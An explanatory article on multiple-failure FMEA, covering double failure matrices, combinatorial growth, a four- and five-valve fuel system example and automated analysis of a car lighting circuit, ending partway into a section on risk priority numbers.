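# Double failure matrices and the growth of failure combinations in multiple-fault FMEA

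## Why failure analysis takes one failure at a time

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole. The US military issued the first procedure for it in November 1949. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page for its safety engineers, the method later spread to aerospace and NASA's Apollo programme in the 1960s, and then to other industries, notably car making. Analysts normally consider one failure at a time. Many accidents happen only when two or more failures occur together, but the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what anyone can examine.

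### The worksheet and its assumption

A failure mode is one specific way in which a part can fail. In *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. It can fail by delivering nothing, too little, too much, or a flow that fluctuates too widely, and each of these failure modes gets its own line on a worksheet. Their worksheet has twelve columns, including causes, means of detection and failure rates, but four are enough to show the principle.

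The example below is a car on a long trip. It uses the severity classes from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which run from I (catastrophic, with possible death or loss of the whole system) through II (critical) and III (marginal, which includes delay) to IV (minor, at worst an unscheduled repair).

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the trip | Severity |
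|---|---|---|---|
| Road tyre | Slow puncture | Driver stops and fits the spare; delay | III |
| Road tyre | Burst at speed | Driver may lose control | I |
| Spare tyre | Flat | None; needs air or repair | IV |
| Jack | Seized | None; needs replacement | IV |

The analyst fills in each line as if everything else worked. The Department of Defense tells analysts to treat each failure as "the only failure in the system". ECSS's *Space product assurance* (2009), the FMEA standard for European space projects, contains the same instruction, with a note that this excludes combinations of failures. In the table, the slow puncture is rated III only because the spare is sound, and the flat spare is rated IV only because all four road tyres are holding air. No line covers a puncture with a flat spare, which would leave the driver stranded.

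The Ministry of Defence describes the main use of the method as checking that no single component failure can cause a catastrophic failure of the system. Single failures are a good place to start because a component that can do this usually dominates the risk. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a text for US nuclear regulators, show this with two amplifiers in parallel. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. 90% of failures are "open" (the amplifier goes dead and its twin carries on), 5% are short circuits, which bring down the whole system, and 5% are of other kinds, which are cautiously assumed to do the same. The chance of a system failure from a single cause is four times 0.00005 (two amplifiers, each with two such kinds of failure), or 0.0002. If the amplifiers fail independently, the chance that both fail open is 0.0009 squared, about 0.0000008, which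 is roughly 250 times smaller, so an engineer with a limited budget should deal with the short circuits first.

### What the flat spare adds

The puncture and the flat spare together make a failure combination, which means two or more failure modes present at the same time. The order of a combination is the number of failures in it, so this one has order two. With a seized jack as well, it would have order three.

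Two failures are independent if one occurring doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both occur is then the product of their individual probabilities. A driver with a 1 in 100 chance of a puncture on a trip, and a 1 in 50 chance that the spare is flat, has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being stuck with a puncture and a flat spare.

That figure is too low if one cause can produce both failures. All five tyres may come from the same faulty batch, or the owner may never check any of them. When one event or condition produces several failures, engineers call it a common cause failure. Even a small share of such failures can outweigh the independent ones. If one in a hundred of the amplifiers' open failures comes from something that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the chance that both go dead is at least 0.000009, about eleven times the figure from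 multiplication. Risktec's *What is Failure Modes and Effects Analysis?*, a consultancy's introduction to the method, lists the neglect of common causes among the method's limitations, because the analyst looks at one component at a time.

The flat spare is also a latent fault, which stays hidden until an inspection finds it or somebody needs the part. Lundteigen and Rausand's example is a standby pump that will not start. A failure is an event that leaves behind a state called a fault, which can last for years. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicle electronics, defines latent faults more narrowly but shares the idea that they stay hidden.

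A latent fault is more dangerous the less often someone checks for it. For a part that fails at a low, constant rate λ, with a time τ between inspections, the chance that it has failed by the end of the interval is roughly λτ. If a spare tire goes flat once in twenty years on average, that chance is about 1 in 20 with yearly checks and about 1 in 240 with monthly checks.

### Exceptions to the rule

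The Department of Defense's rule has an exception for this situation. If nothing would alert the operator to a failure, the analyst must consider a second failure that could turn the first into a critical or catastrophic condition. For a backup item, the analyst must also include the conditions that created the need for it, so the line for the spare tyre would have to include the puncture. The same paragraph requires analysts to identify other dangerous multiple failures but gives no method for finding them.

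Under ECSS, analysts instead assign severity as though no backup existed, and add the letter R where one does. A puncture would be rated as severely as a stranded car, with an R to show that the car is stranded only if the spare also fails. This keeps the worst outcome visible, but it does not lead analysts to examine how the spare might fail, or whether it would fail for the same reason as the road tyre.

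Aviation authorities go further. The US regulator, the FAA, advises designers in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) to assume further failures on the same flight, whether detected or latent, unless their joint probability with the first is extremely small. It has since set explicit limits for catastrophes that require one latent failure and one other failure. According to MathPages, a personal website, the latent failure's rate multiplied by the time between checks must now be less than 1/1000 (λτ < 1/1000). A spare tyre that leaks once in twenty years on average would need a check about once a week to meet that limit.

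### Redundancy turns single failures into pairs

Safety engineers care about pairs of failures largely because of how they fix single failures. When one part's failure would bring down the system, they often add a second part that can do the same job, so that the system fails only if both parts fail. If they do this thoroughly, the worksheet lists no critical single failures, and any accident would then require a combination of failures that they have not analysed.

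A ballast system worksheet reproduced by the Ministry of Defence shows this in practice. One line covers a blocked sea chest, the opening in the hull through which seawater enters the ballast tanks, and lists "Redundancy 3 other sea chests" among the safeguards. Those chests are a reasonable safeguard against one blockage but a weaker one if the same debris could reach them too, and the worksheet has no line for that case. The Ministry warns that important combinations "may be overlooked" and recommends the method mainly for reasonably simple systems, partly because large redundant ones generate so much unnecessary paperwork.

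Redundancy can also make the calculated probability of failure too low. Vesely and colleagues imagine a system whose failures each have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and whose designers duplicate everything to reach 1 in a million. If the designers had left out events of probability 1 in 10,000 because these lay outside the boundary of the analysis, those events now dominate the probability of system failure, which is about a hundred times higher than calculated.

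### How many combinations there are

With n failure modes there are n choices for the first member of a pair and n − 1 for the second. This counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. The general formula for combinations of order k is

C(n,k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!)

where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Ten times as many failure modes give about a hundred times as many pairs and about a thousand times as many triples.

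| Failure modes | Pairs | Triples | Triples, counting each order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 720 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 970,200 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 997,002,000 |

A vehicle or a plant can plausibly have a thousand failure modes. An analyst who spent one minute on each pair would need more than four years of full-time work, and the triples would take nearly 1,400 years. Excluding impossible combinations, such as a valve stuck open and stuck closed at once, barely reduces the number. If the thousand modes belong to 500 valves with two modes each, it removes only 500 of the 499,500 pairs.

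The last column of the table takes the order of failures into account. The members of a combination of order k can fail in k! orders, so a pair has two and a triple has six. *Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures* (Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example in which the order determines the outcome. A system has a primary component, a standby, and a switch that activates the standby when the primary fails. If the primary fails first and then the switch, the system keeps working because the standby is already running. If the switch fails first, the standby can't start when the primary fails, and the system goes down. For many pairs, such as the two open amplifiers, the order makes no difference, but an analyst has to examine each pair to find out.

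For a very small system, engineers can still examine every pair of failures by hand in a double failure matrix, a table with every failure mode on both axes. For larger systems, they need a way to shorten the list. Vesely and colleagues call identifying all combinations "a truly Herculean task" and consider it a waste of time to pursue failures with little effect or negligible probability. This is sound advice for managing effort, but it is risky as a filter for combinations, because a failure with no effect of its own may be half of a serious pair. Lundteigen and Rausand's procedure lets the analyst stop work on an element if none of its failures has an unacceptable effect on the system, so an analyst who judged the spare tyre by itself would not examine it further.

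### Working forwards and working backwards

In FMEA, the analyst assumes a failure and reasons forward to its effects, which Vesely and colleagues call induction. The alternative, which they call deduction, is to assume that the system has failed in a specific way and reason back to the causes. The standard example is fault tree analysis, in which the analyst puts one unwanted event at the top of a diagram and breaks it down, level by level, into the events that could cause it. These events are joined by AND if all of them must occur and by OR if any one is enough.

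For the stranded car, the top event is "car cannot continue". A road tyre must be flat AND the driver must be unable to change it, because the spare is flat OR the jack has seized. These few steps identify two dangerous pairs, puncture with flat spare and puncture with seized jack. The analyst never had to consider a flat spare with a broken radio, or any of the thousands of other pairs that leave the car running. The triple of puncture, flat spare and seized jack needs no separate study either, because two of its members are already enough. A combination that causes the top event and has no unnecessary members is called a minimal cut set, and Walker and colleagues build their automated analysis on these sets. They say that working backward from the top event avoids much of the growth in combinations that occurs in FMEA.

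A fault tree saves this work, but the analyst must know which system failure to start from. Vesely and colleagues stress that a tree contains only faults that contribute to its top event, and among those only the ones the analyst considers credible. A tree for "car cannot continue" would not show that a passing lorry could hit the driver during a tyre change on a dark motorway. Forward analysis might reveal an outcome that nobody had in mind, if somebody examines the right combination.

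So engineers always leave some combinations out, whichever direction they take, and any rule for doing so is a pruning rule. The bluntest is to assume that everything else works, which removes every combination of two or more failures. A probability cut-off is only as good as its assumption that failures are independent. Readers of any analysis of combined failures can ask which combinations the analysts examined, what rule they used to drop the rest, and what that rule misses.

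## The double failure matrix for a four-valve fuel system

Vesely and colleagues give a worked example of a double failure matrix in their handbook. Two parallel pipes, line A and line B, carry fuel from a supply to a motor. Each line has a block valve and a control valve in series. The block valve can only be fully open or fully closed, while the control valve can also be partly open to regulate the flow.

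The system can fail in two ways: no fuel reaches the motor when it needs some ("no flow"), or fuel keeps coming when the operator wants to stop it ("unstoppable flow"). With only one line and one valve, a valve stuck closed would cause no flow, and a valve stuck open would cause unstoppable flow. The second valve in each line protects against a valve stuck open, because either valve can stop the flow in that line. The second line protects against a valve stuck closed. No single valve failure can therefore cause either outcome, so a worksheet that considers one failure at a time would contain eight entries, none of them critical.

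### Rating a failure by what could follow it

The handbook numbers its severity categories in the opposite order from the Department of Defense's classes, with Category I the mildest and Category IV the worst.

- I (negligible): a loss of function with no effect on the system.
- II (marginal): the system works less well but remains available, as when one of two pumps fails and either can do the job.
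- III (critical): the system is out of action, as when a component failure disables a safety system.
- IV (catastrophic): the consequences are severe and can include injuries or deaths, as when a pressure vessel bursts.

In the fuel system, no flow counts as IV and unstoppable flow as III.

A rating depends on what else the analyst assumes has already failed. The loss of one pump is marginal if the other works and critical if it doesn't. A rating of II on its own can therefore describe either a failure that is one more failure away from disaster or one that will never be more than a nuisance.

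NERVA, the American programme to develop a nuclear rocket engine, used finer categories. Its engineers had a strong reason to care about the difference. According to Rawlins and Thomas (2023), in *Reliability Assessment of Nuclear Thermal Engine Configuration and Health Monitoring System*, the programme had made safety and reliability its overriding considerations by 1961, and this pushed the design towards as few catastrophic failure modes as possible. The NERVA scheme replaces Category II with three others:

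| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IIA | A second failure would lead to Category III |
| IIB | A second failure would lead to Category IV |
| IIC | A safety problem whose effect depends on the situation |

An example of IIC is the loss of all backup power on a site, which does no harm as long as the outside supply keeps running. The flat spare tyre had the mildest rating on the car's worksheet, but it would move up to IIA if a stranded car counts as critical, because a single puncture would then strand the car.

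### Filling in the matrix

Four valves that can each stick open or closed have eight failure modes, which form 28 pairs. Four of these pairs are impossible because a valve can't be stuck open and closed at once, so 24 remain. In the matrix below, BV is a block valve, CV is a control valve, and the last letter is the line. The diagonal shows each single failure and, in brackets, the number of second failures that would lead to category III or IV. A dash marks an impossible pair. The handbook prints every pair twice, once on each side of the diagonal, but one side is enough.

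| | BVA open | BVA closed | CVA open | CVA closed | BVB open | BVB closed | CVB open | CVB closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BVA open** | IIA (1) | – | III | IIB | IIA | IIA or IIB | IIA | IIA or IIB |
| **BVA closed** | | IIB (2) | IIB | IIB | IIA or IIB | IV | IIA or IIB | IV |
| **CVA open** | | | IIA (1) | – | IIA | IIA or IIB | IIA | IIA or IIB |
| **CVA closed** | | | | IIB (2) | IIA or IIB | IV | IIA or IIB | IV |
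| **BVB open** | | | | | IIA (1) | – | III | IIB |
| **BVB closed** | | | | | | IIB (2) | IIB | IIB |
| **CVB open** | | | | | | | IIA (1) | – |
| **CVB closed** | | | | | | | | IIB (2) |

If block valve A sticks open, control valve A can still shut off line A, so the system works as before. If control valve A then sticks open too, fuel runs through line A whatever the operator does. Only this second failure leads to III or IV, so the diagonal cell is marked IIA with one way. If block valve A sticks closed instead, the motor depends on line B, and either of line B's valves can cut off the fuel by sticking closed. That cell is marked IIB with two ways.

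Eight of the 24 possible pairs involve two valves in the same line. In two of these, one for each line, both valves stick open and the flow cannot be stopped. The other six put one line out of use and leave the other fully working.

The remaining 16 pairs have one failed valve in each line. In four of them, both valves stick closed and the motor gets no fuel. In another four, both stick open, but each line still has one valve that can close. In the last eight, one valve sticks open and the other sticks closed, so one line carries no fuel and the other relies on a single working valve. If that valve sticks open, the result is III, and if it sticks closed, the result is IV, so these cells read "IIA or IIB".

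So two pairs cause unstoppable flow, four cause no flow, and the system can tolerate the other 18.

In the off-diagonal cells, IIA and IIB refer to a third failure, since two have already happened. In this design, every dangerous combination of three failures contains one of the six dangerous pairs. For example, if both valves in line A are stuck closed, a closed block valve B would cut off the fuel, but it would also do so if only one of the line A valves were stuck closed. The six pairs are therefore the complete list of minimal cut sets for stuck valves.

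### Counting the ways into disaster

Vesely and colleagues then use only the diagonal. Adding up its entries gives four ways into Category III and eight ways into Category IV. These totals are twice the number of dangerous pairs because each pair is counted in both orders. For example, block valve A followed by control valve A is one way into Category III and the reverse order is another, though both leave the same two valves stuck open.

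The double count is harmless in a comparison of two designs, since it doubles the figures for both, but it would distort a probability calculation. If each valve independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck closed, the chance of no flow is about four in a million. An analyst who used the count of eight from the diagonal would get about eight in a million.

The diagonal also helps in deciding what to repair first. Under the original four categories, all eight single failures would be rated II. The NERVA categories and the counts show that a valve stuck closed is more urgent than one stuck open, because it can lead to a catastrophe in two ways, while a valve stuck open can lead to a critical failure in one.

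### A fifth valve

The handbook compares this system with an alternative in which a short pipe connects the two lines between the block valves and the control valves. The pipe has its own block valve, BVX. Fuel that enters through either block valve, A or B, can now leave through either control valve.

A fifth valve connecting the two lines helps when the block valve on one line and the control valve on the other stick closed. If block valve A and control valve B are stuck closed, the four-valve system delivers no fuel. With five valves, fuel enters through block valve B, crosses over and leaves through control valve A. The same applies to block valve B and control valve A, with the path reversed. The only pairs that still stop all the fuel when stuck closed are the two block valves and the two control valves.

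The number of pairs that prevent flow therefore falls from four to two (from eight ways to four in the handbook's count). Two pairs still cause unstoppable flow. Vesely and colleagues conclude that the five-valve design is better because it has as many ways to reach Category III as the four-valve design and about half as many to reach Category IV.

Their matrix for this design has ten failure modes, but they fill in only the diagonal. They rate both BVX failures, stuck open and stuck closed, as Category I (negligible). They note that BVX stuck closed essentially turns the system back into the original one, and that BVX stuck open leaves a pipe between the lines, but they don't work out the effect of either in combination with other failures.

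If BVX is stuck closed, the fuel can no longer cross over. All the fuel will then stop if block valve A and control valve B are also stuck closed, or if block valve B and control valve A are, just as it did with four valves. The two double failures that the fifth valve removed are therefore now triple failures that include BVX.

If BVX, block valve A and control valve B are all stuck open, fuel enters through block valve A, crosses over through BVX and leaves through control valve B. The two valves that still work are not on this path, so they cannot stop the flow. In the four-valve system, having block valve A and control valve B stuck open was tolerable because each line still had a working valve. BVX, block valve B and control valve A form a second triple of the same kind.

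| Minimal cut sets | Four valves: pairs | Four valves: triples | Five valves: pairs | Five valves: triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow (IV) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unstoppable flow (III) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The negligible rating for BVX is correct under the NERVA definitions, because a stuck BVX becomes a category III or IV only after two further failures. But the scheme has no category for such a failure, so BVX gets the same rating as a part that could never contribute to a disaster. Similarly, a worksheet of single failures does not distinguish a failure that is dangerous in combination with one other from a failure that is harmless.

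Filling in the rest of the matrix would not show the triple failures either. The cell for block valve A and BVX both stuck closed would be IIB, the same as for block valve A stuck closed alone. With BVX also stuck closed, two further failures would each stop the fuel instead of one, but the handbook gives the number of such failures only for single failures.

A grid of triples would need a third axis and 1,000 cells, although only 80 different triples are physically possible. *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2014) says that most analyses stop at single faults because of the effort of working out multiple faults. With a fault tree for "no flow", an analyst would find the two relevant triples without searching through the other 78.

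### How far to trust the count

If failures are independent and rare, the hidden triples barely weaken the case for the fifth valve. With a 1 in 1,000 chance for each failure mode, the chance of no flow is about 4 in a million with four valves and 2.002 in a million with five, of which the triples contribute only 0.002 in a million.

BVX may be less reliable than that when somebody finally needs it. If it normally stays closed and has no work to do until other valves fail, it could be stuck for years without anyone noticing, like the flat spare. Let q be the chance that any of the other valves is stuck closed, and x the chance that BVX is. The chance of no flow is then about

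2q² + 2q²x = 2q²(1 + x)

With q at 1 in 1,000 and x at 1 in 20, this is 2.1 in a million. Even if BVX never opened, the result would be 4q², the same as with four valves.

The fifth valve, BVX, can only increase the chance of unstoppable flow. If each of the other valves has probability r of being stuck open, and BVX has probability y, then the probability of unstoppable flow is about 2r² with four valves and about 2r²(1 + y) with five. The handbook's count is the same for both designs only because it goes no further than pairs of failures. An engineer would have reason to prefer four valves in a furnace, where unstoppable flow might well be the worse of the two outcomes.

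Treating all pairs as equally likely can cause a larger error. Suppose that a control valve has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking closed and a block valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance. With four valves, each line has about an 11 in 1,000 chance of carrying no fuel, so the chance of no flow is about 121 in a million. With five valves and a working BVX, the chance that both control valves stick closed is 100 in a million and the chance that both block valves do is 1 in a million, for a total of 101 in a million. The fifth valve removes half of the dangerous pairs but only about a sixth of the risk, because the most likely pair remains. Better control valves might be a better use of the money.

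The matrix also doesn't show whether one event could cause both failures in a cell. Dirt in the fuel, for instance, might jam both control valves. But an engineer can use the matrix to narrow the search for common causes by starting with the six cells marked III or IV.

The matrix's results also depend on which failure modes it lists. The handbook's control valves can sit partly open in normal use, but the matrix lists them only as stuck fully open or fully closed. A control valve stuck halfway, together with a block valve stuck open in the same line, would also let fuel flow with no way to stop it. Adding that mode for both control valves raises the number of possible failure pairs in the four-valve system from 24 to 37.

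Vesely and colleagues consider the method feasible only for relatively simple systems. For a plant with a thousand failure modes, the matrix would have a million cells. The authors describe exhaustive analysis in general as "a luxury that we cannot afford", and they think methods that reason forward from failures mostly serve to give an overview, which is often enough.

### A matrix of failure pairs at BMW

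Engineers have since used software to help them work with a much larger matrix. In *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) describe how they checked part of an automated driving system for BMW. A driver who is not watching the road can't take over immediately, so the car has to keep driving after a failure. It has a main channel and a backup channel, each able to steer and brake. The arbitration logic, software that runs across several control units, chooses between normal operation and three fallback modes. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit of 200 milliseconds for activating a working fallback.

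The engineers received their safety requirements as a matrix with 39 basic failure states on each axis, including broken control units, lost communication and power cuts. The diagonal covers single failures and the other cells cover pairs. Each cell specifies the operating mode that the car must end up in, whereas a cell in the valve matrix records what the analyst expects to happen.

To check whether the logic meets these requirements, the engineers used a model checker, a program that searches a formal model's possible behaviour for rule violations. Their model had 69 state variables, and they limited the search to a fixed number of steps to keep it manageable. Schmid and colleagues report detecting failures that other analyses would have missed.

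In the valve matrix, the half below the diagonal repeats the half above it. The BMW matrix needs both halves because the order of failures matters. Its rows give the first failure and its columns the second, which may occur after the first has already put the car into a fallback mode. The matrix therefore has 1,482 ordered pairs, including any impossible ones. Extending the analysis to three failures would give 54,834 ordered triples.

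Schmid and colleagues consider at most two failures at a time. They cite ISO 26262 for that limit, which also helps keep the model checker from running out of time or memory. They also assume that engineers have prevented dependent failures by other means. Their analysis would not cover a backup that matters only after two other parts have failed, such as BVX in the fuel system, either.

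## Automated analysis of failure combinations in a car lighting circuit

The BMW engineers had a list of required outcomes to check their system against, but most electrical circuits have no such list, so someone has to work out what each combination of failures does. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, built AutoSteve, a program that does this by simulation. Price (1997) describes applying it to the exterior lights of a typical family car, a circuit with 90 components and 214 failure modes. He thinks no engineer could work out the effects of every pair of failures by hand. AutoSteve can simulate combinations of any order, although car makers had until then used it only for single failures.

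### How the program works out an effect

AutoSteve reads the circuit from the drawing software that the engineers already use. It gives each part of the circuit one of three resistances: zero (such as a closed switch), "load" (a finite resistance, such as that of a bulb) or infinite (such as an open switch). The program traces where current can flow, without calculating its size in amperes, and then checks whether the current has changed the state of any component. If current flows through the coil of a relay, for example, the relay's switch closes. The program then updates the resistances and traces the current again, until nothing more changes.

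To simulate a failure, the program replaces a component's normal description with a faulty one. For example, it models a relay with a burned-out coil as a relay whose switch never closes.

The result is a long list of component states that would be very hard to read. Engineers therefore define functions, which are things the car does for its user, and specify which components must carry current for each one. "Full headlights on", for instance, requires four components to be active. AutoSteve operates all the switches in the healthy circuit and records which functions occur. It repeats this with the failure in place and compares the two records. The failure's effect consists of the functions that don't occur when they should and those that occur when they shouldn't.

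The simulation can reveal effects that surprise an experienced engineer. *AutoSteve*, a later paper by Price on the commercial version, describes a headlamp circuit in which the left headlamp cluster had lost its connection to ground. The engineer expected two lamps to light, but eight did. The engineer first suspected a mistake in the model, then traced the current and found it running backwards through shared fuses and switches.

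Automated analysis of all 214 single failures in the lighting circuit took about a minute on a workstation of the time. An engineer could finish the report within a day, compared with several weeks by hand.

### From 10^64 combinations to 342

There are 2^214 − 1 (about 2.6 × 10^64) possible combinations of one or more of the 214 failure modes. The program shortens the list before and after the simulation.

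| Stage | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| All selections from 214 failure modes | about 2.6 × 10^64 |
| After removing contradictory and unlikely combinations | 6,735 |
| After removing combinations with "uninteresting" effects | 342 |

The final 342 are the 214 single failures, all of which stay in the report, and 128 multiple failures.

According to Price, leaving out contradictory combinations, such as a wire that is both disconnected and shorted to ground, reduces the total slightly. If the failure modes are spread as evenly as possible over the components, this removes only 158 of the 22,791 pairs, but a much larger share of the higher-order combinations. If each component can have only one failure at a time, at most about 1.5 × 10^47 combinations remain, which is a tiny fraction of the original number but still far too many to simulate.

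The likelihood cut-off accounts for most of the remaining reduction in the number of combinations. Each failure mode has an occurrence ratio, such as 1 in 2,000. The program multiplies the ratios of the failures in a combination and keeps the combination only if the product is greater than 1 in 10^9. Engineers can change this limit. The program applies the rule before the simulation, so it does not determine the effects of the rejected combinations.

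Simulating the 6,735 remaining combinations took about an hour and a half. Price considers it impractical for an engineer to read a report of that length, so the program then compares the effects of each multiple failure with those of its members. Let D(X) be the set of function differences caused by failure X, and D(X,Y) the set caused by X and Y together. The pair is "not interesting" if any of these is true:

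- D(X,Y) = D(X)
- D(X,Y) = D(Y)
- D(X,Y) = D(X) ∪ D(Y)

In the first two cases, one of the failures accounts for all the effects. In the third, the pair produces exactly the effects that the two failures produce separately. Of the 6,521 multiple failures the program simulated, about 2% passed this test.

The test is good at finding failed backups. In the four-valve fuel system, one block valve stuck closed produces no differences, but two stuck closed cause a loss of fuel. Neither failure produces this difference alone, so the pair would stay in the report, as would the other five dangerous pairs.

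Price says the test can be extended to larger combinations, but he doesn't explain how. If the program compares a triple only with its three single failures, a dangerous pair plus any harmless third failure will also count as interesting. Some of the 128 entries could then repeat others. An analysis based on minimal cut sets would exclude such triples.

### What the likelihood cut-off drops

Price defends the cut-off by pointing out that many combinations of four or more failures have a vanishingly small probability. But the cut-off also removed most of the pairs. The program simulated 6,521 multiple failures. Even if all of them were pairs, it left out 16,270 of the 22,791 pairs (71%), and contradictions can explain only a few of those.

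The program needed about 0.8 seconds per combination, so it could have simulated every pair in about five hours. Computing time was therefore not a good reason to leave pairs out. The 1.6 million triples would have taken about 15 days, and the combinations of four failures more than two years. An engineer could have run all the pairs overnight and applied the cut-off only to combinations of three or more failures.

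Price and Taylor (2002), in *Automated multiple failure FMEA*, applied their selective strategy to a range of electrical subsystems and concluded that it works well for realistically complex ones. They give a different reason for being selective: engineers could not read, understand and act on a full report even if a computer produced it. However, the "interesting" test already shortens the report considerably. If 2% of all pairs had passed it, the engineer would have had about 450 to read, which is a lot but not hopeless.

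Which pairs the cut-off removes depends on the occurrence ratios. Johnson, in *FMECA*, reproduces a car-industry scale on which the ratios run from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500,000. With ratios from that scale and the default limit, a pair would have to meet these conditions:

| Occurrence ratio of one failure | Rarest second failure that passes the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,500,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 150,000 |
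| 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,500,000 | 1 in 400 |

The rule is therefore most likely to exclude pairs of reliable parts. This is awkward for safety, because designers tend to prevent serious outcomes by duplicating reliable parts. If each part fails in 1 in 150,000 cases, the program would not simulate the failure of both, however bad the result. It would also omit the triples in the five-valve fuel system if each valve had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck, because the likelihood of each triple would be exactly 1 in 10^9 and the rule requires more than that.

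Limiting the probability of each combination also doesn't set a fixed limit on their total probability. Each of the 16,270 missing pairs has a probability of at most 1 in 10^9, but together they could have a probability of up to about 1 in 60,000. The true figure may be much lower, since many pairs could be far below the limit. An engineer could check by adding up the likelihoods of the rejected pairs, without any simulation.

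Price also overstates the case for putting single failures at the top of a mechanic's list of suspects when he says that no pair of failures is more likely than any single failure. A pair can't be more likely than either of its own members, but it can be more likely than some other single failure. Two independent failures with ratios of 1 in 80 each occur together in 1 in 6,400 cases, so the pair is more likely than a single failure with a ratio of 1 in 15,000.

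### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the failures are independent. Price discusses one kind of dependence, in which one failure causes another. For example, a short circuit often blows a fuse. The simulation treats the blown fuse as a consequence of the short circuit, so this case appears in the report as a single failure with the short circuit's full probability. The cut-off therefore doesn't remove it as an unlikely pair.

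This works for failures that spread through the circuit, but not for a cause outside it. Suppose water gets into a connector and damages two wires, each of which fails in 1 in 150,000 cars. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives 1 in 22.5 billion for the pair, so the program drops it. But if only 1 in 100 of the first wire's failures comes from water that also damages the second, the pair's likelihood is at least 1 in 15 million, more than 60 times the limit.

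A circuit diagram doesn't show which wires run through the same damp part of the car. Bell (2004), in *Hierarchy and function*, a technical report from the same university, acknowledges that a wire's location affects its chance of a short circuit and that the load on a component can affect its chance of failing. An engineer could account for a shared location by listing "water in connector" as a single failure mode that damages both wires. The program would then simulate it along with the other single failures, but only if the engineer had thought to list it. Redundant sensors in automated cars raise the same problem, because their failures may not be independent either.

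### Two broken beams and a dark road

Price gives an example of a pair of failures that the "interesting" test removes. One failure stops the main headlight beams from working, and the other stops the dipped beams. Together they stop both, which is the union of their separate effects, so the pair is not interesting.

A driver who loses the main beams can continue on dipped beams, and one who loses the dipped beams can use the main beams, which will dazzle other drivers but still light the road. A driver who loses both on an unlit road at night can't see where the car is going. The report would list each failure separately, with a rating that assumes the other beams work, and would have no entry for the pair.

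The union rule makes more sense for finding faults in a broken car, the main subject of Price's paper, than for safety analysis. A mechanic who finds that neither set of beams works can look up the two symptoms separately and repair both faults, so an entry for the pair would add nothing. But a safety engineer needs to know how severe the effects of failures can be, which makes that entry one of the more important in the report.

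Bell (2004), in *The role of functional decomposition*, suggests a change to the list of functions that would help. He adds a higher-level function, "light road", which either the main beams or the dipped beams can fulfil. His purpose is to let the program rate the loss of all headlamp output as more severe than the loss of the main beams alone. The new function would also change the result of the "interesting" test:

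| Failure | Functions lost |
|---|---|
| Main beams fail | Main beams |
| Dipped beams fail | Dipped beams |
| Both fail | Main beams, dipped beams, light road |

The last set now contains an element that is in neither of the other two, so it is no longer their union. The pair therefore stays in the report without any change to the test.

However, whether the test keeps the headlight pair depends on how the program defines "light road". The driver's switch selects either main or dipped beams. If the program checks the function separately at each switch position, the road will be dark whenever the driver selects the broken beams, even if the others work. Each single failure then counts as a loss of "light road", so the pair adds nothing to the union and the test removes it again. Bell, Snooke and Price define the OR combination of functions this way in *Functional decomposition for interpretation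 of model based simulation*. If one function has failed and the other is not switched on, the higher-level function counts as failed. To keep the headlight pair, the program would have to treat "light road" as lost only when no switch position lights the road.

Another solution is to compare severities. Bell and colleagues give a higher-level function its own severity score, which applies when all its parts fail. In their example of a warning with a lamp and a sound, losing the lamp has a severity of 7, and losing both has a higher severity. The program could keep any combination that is more severe than each of its individual failures, even if its list of effects contains only the effects of those failures combined.

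Either solution requires an engineer to realise that two functions can stand in for each other. This is easy with headlights but may be harder with functions that occur when they shouldn't. Bell's example is a warning lamp and a warning sound that both come on by mistake. Together they give a clear false warning, which may have worse consequences than either alone. The union rule would remove this pair too, unless somebody had defined "false warning" as a separate effect.

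### Failures that the circuit model leaves out

The count of 2.6 × 10^64 covers only one subsystem of the car. It excludes combinations of a failure in the lights with one in the central locking, because the engineers analyse the two circuits separately. Price names this as a limitation. Some of the hardest faults to diagnose involve one failure in each of two subsystems, and interactions between subsystems cause some of the worst design problems. His group was working on ways to identify which other subsystems a failure might affect.

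This boundary can exclude a very large number of pairs. A car with 20 subsystems the size of the lighting circuit would have about 9.2 million pairs of failure modes, 95% of them involving two subsystems. Most of these cross-subsystem pairs would probably be harmless, since many subsystems have little to do with each other. But subsystems that share a fuse, a ground connection or a control unit would be worth simulating together. In his later paper, Price says that the method can simulate a car's complete electrical system, so the boundary seems to reflect working practice more than a technical limit.

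The three levels of resistance also exclude faults that develop gradually. A corroded wire may carry some current but too little to close a relay, but in the model it either carries current or doesn't. Two slightly corroded connections might each be tolerable but together stop the relay from closing. *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, from the same university, describes a later version with many levels of resistance, each vastly greater than the one below. But its rule for two resistances in series takes the larger instead of adding them. Two equally corroded connections therefore have the same effect as one, and the "interesting" test would drop the pair. Engineers need a numerical simulation to find out whether the relay closes, and it requires actual resistances, which they usually don't have until later in the design.

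### Selecting combinations by risk priority number

The likelihood cut-off does not account for severity. Analysts who want to include it can use the risk priority number, which Bell defines as the product of scores for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how likely it is to go undetected. Each score commonly runs from 1 to 10.

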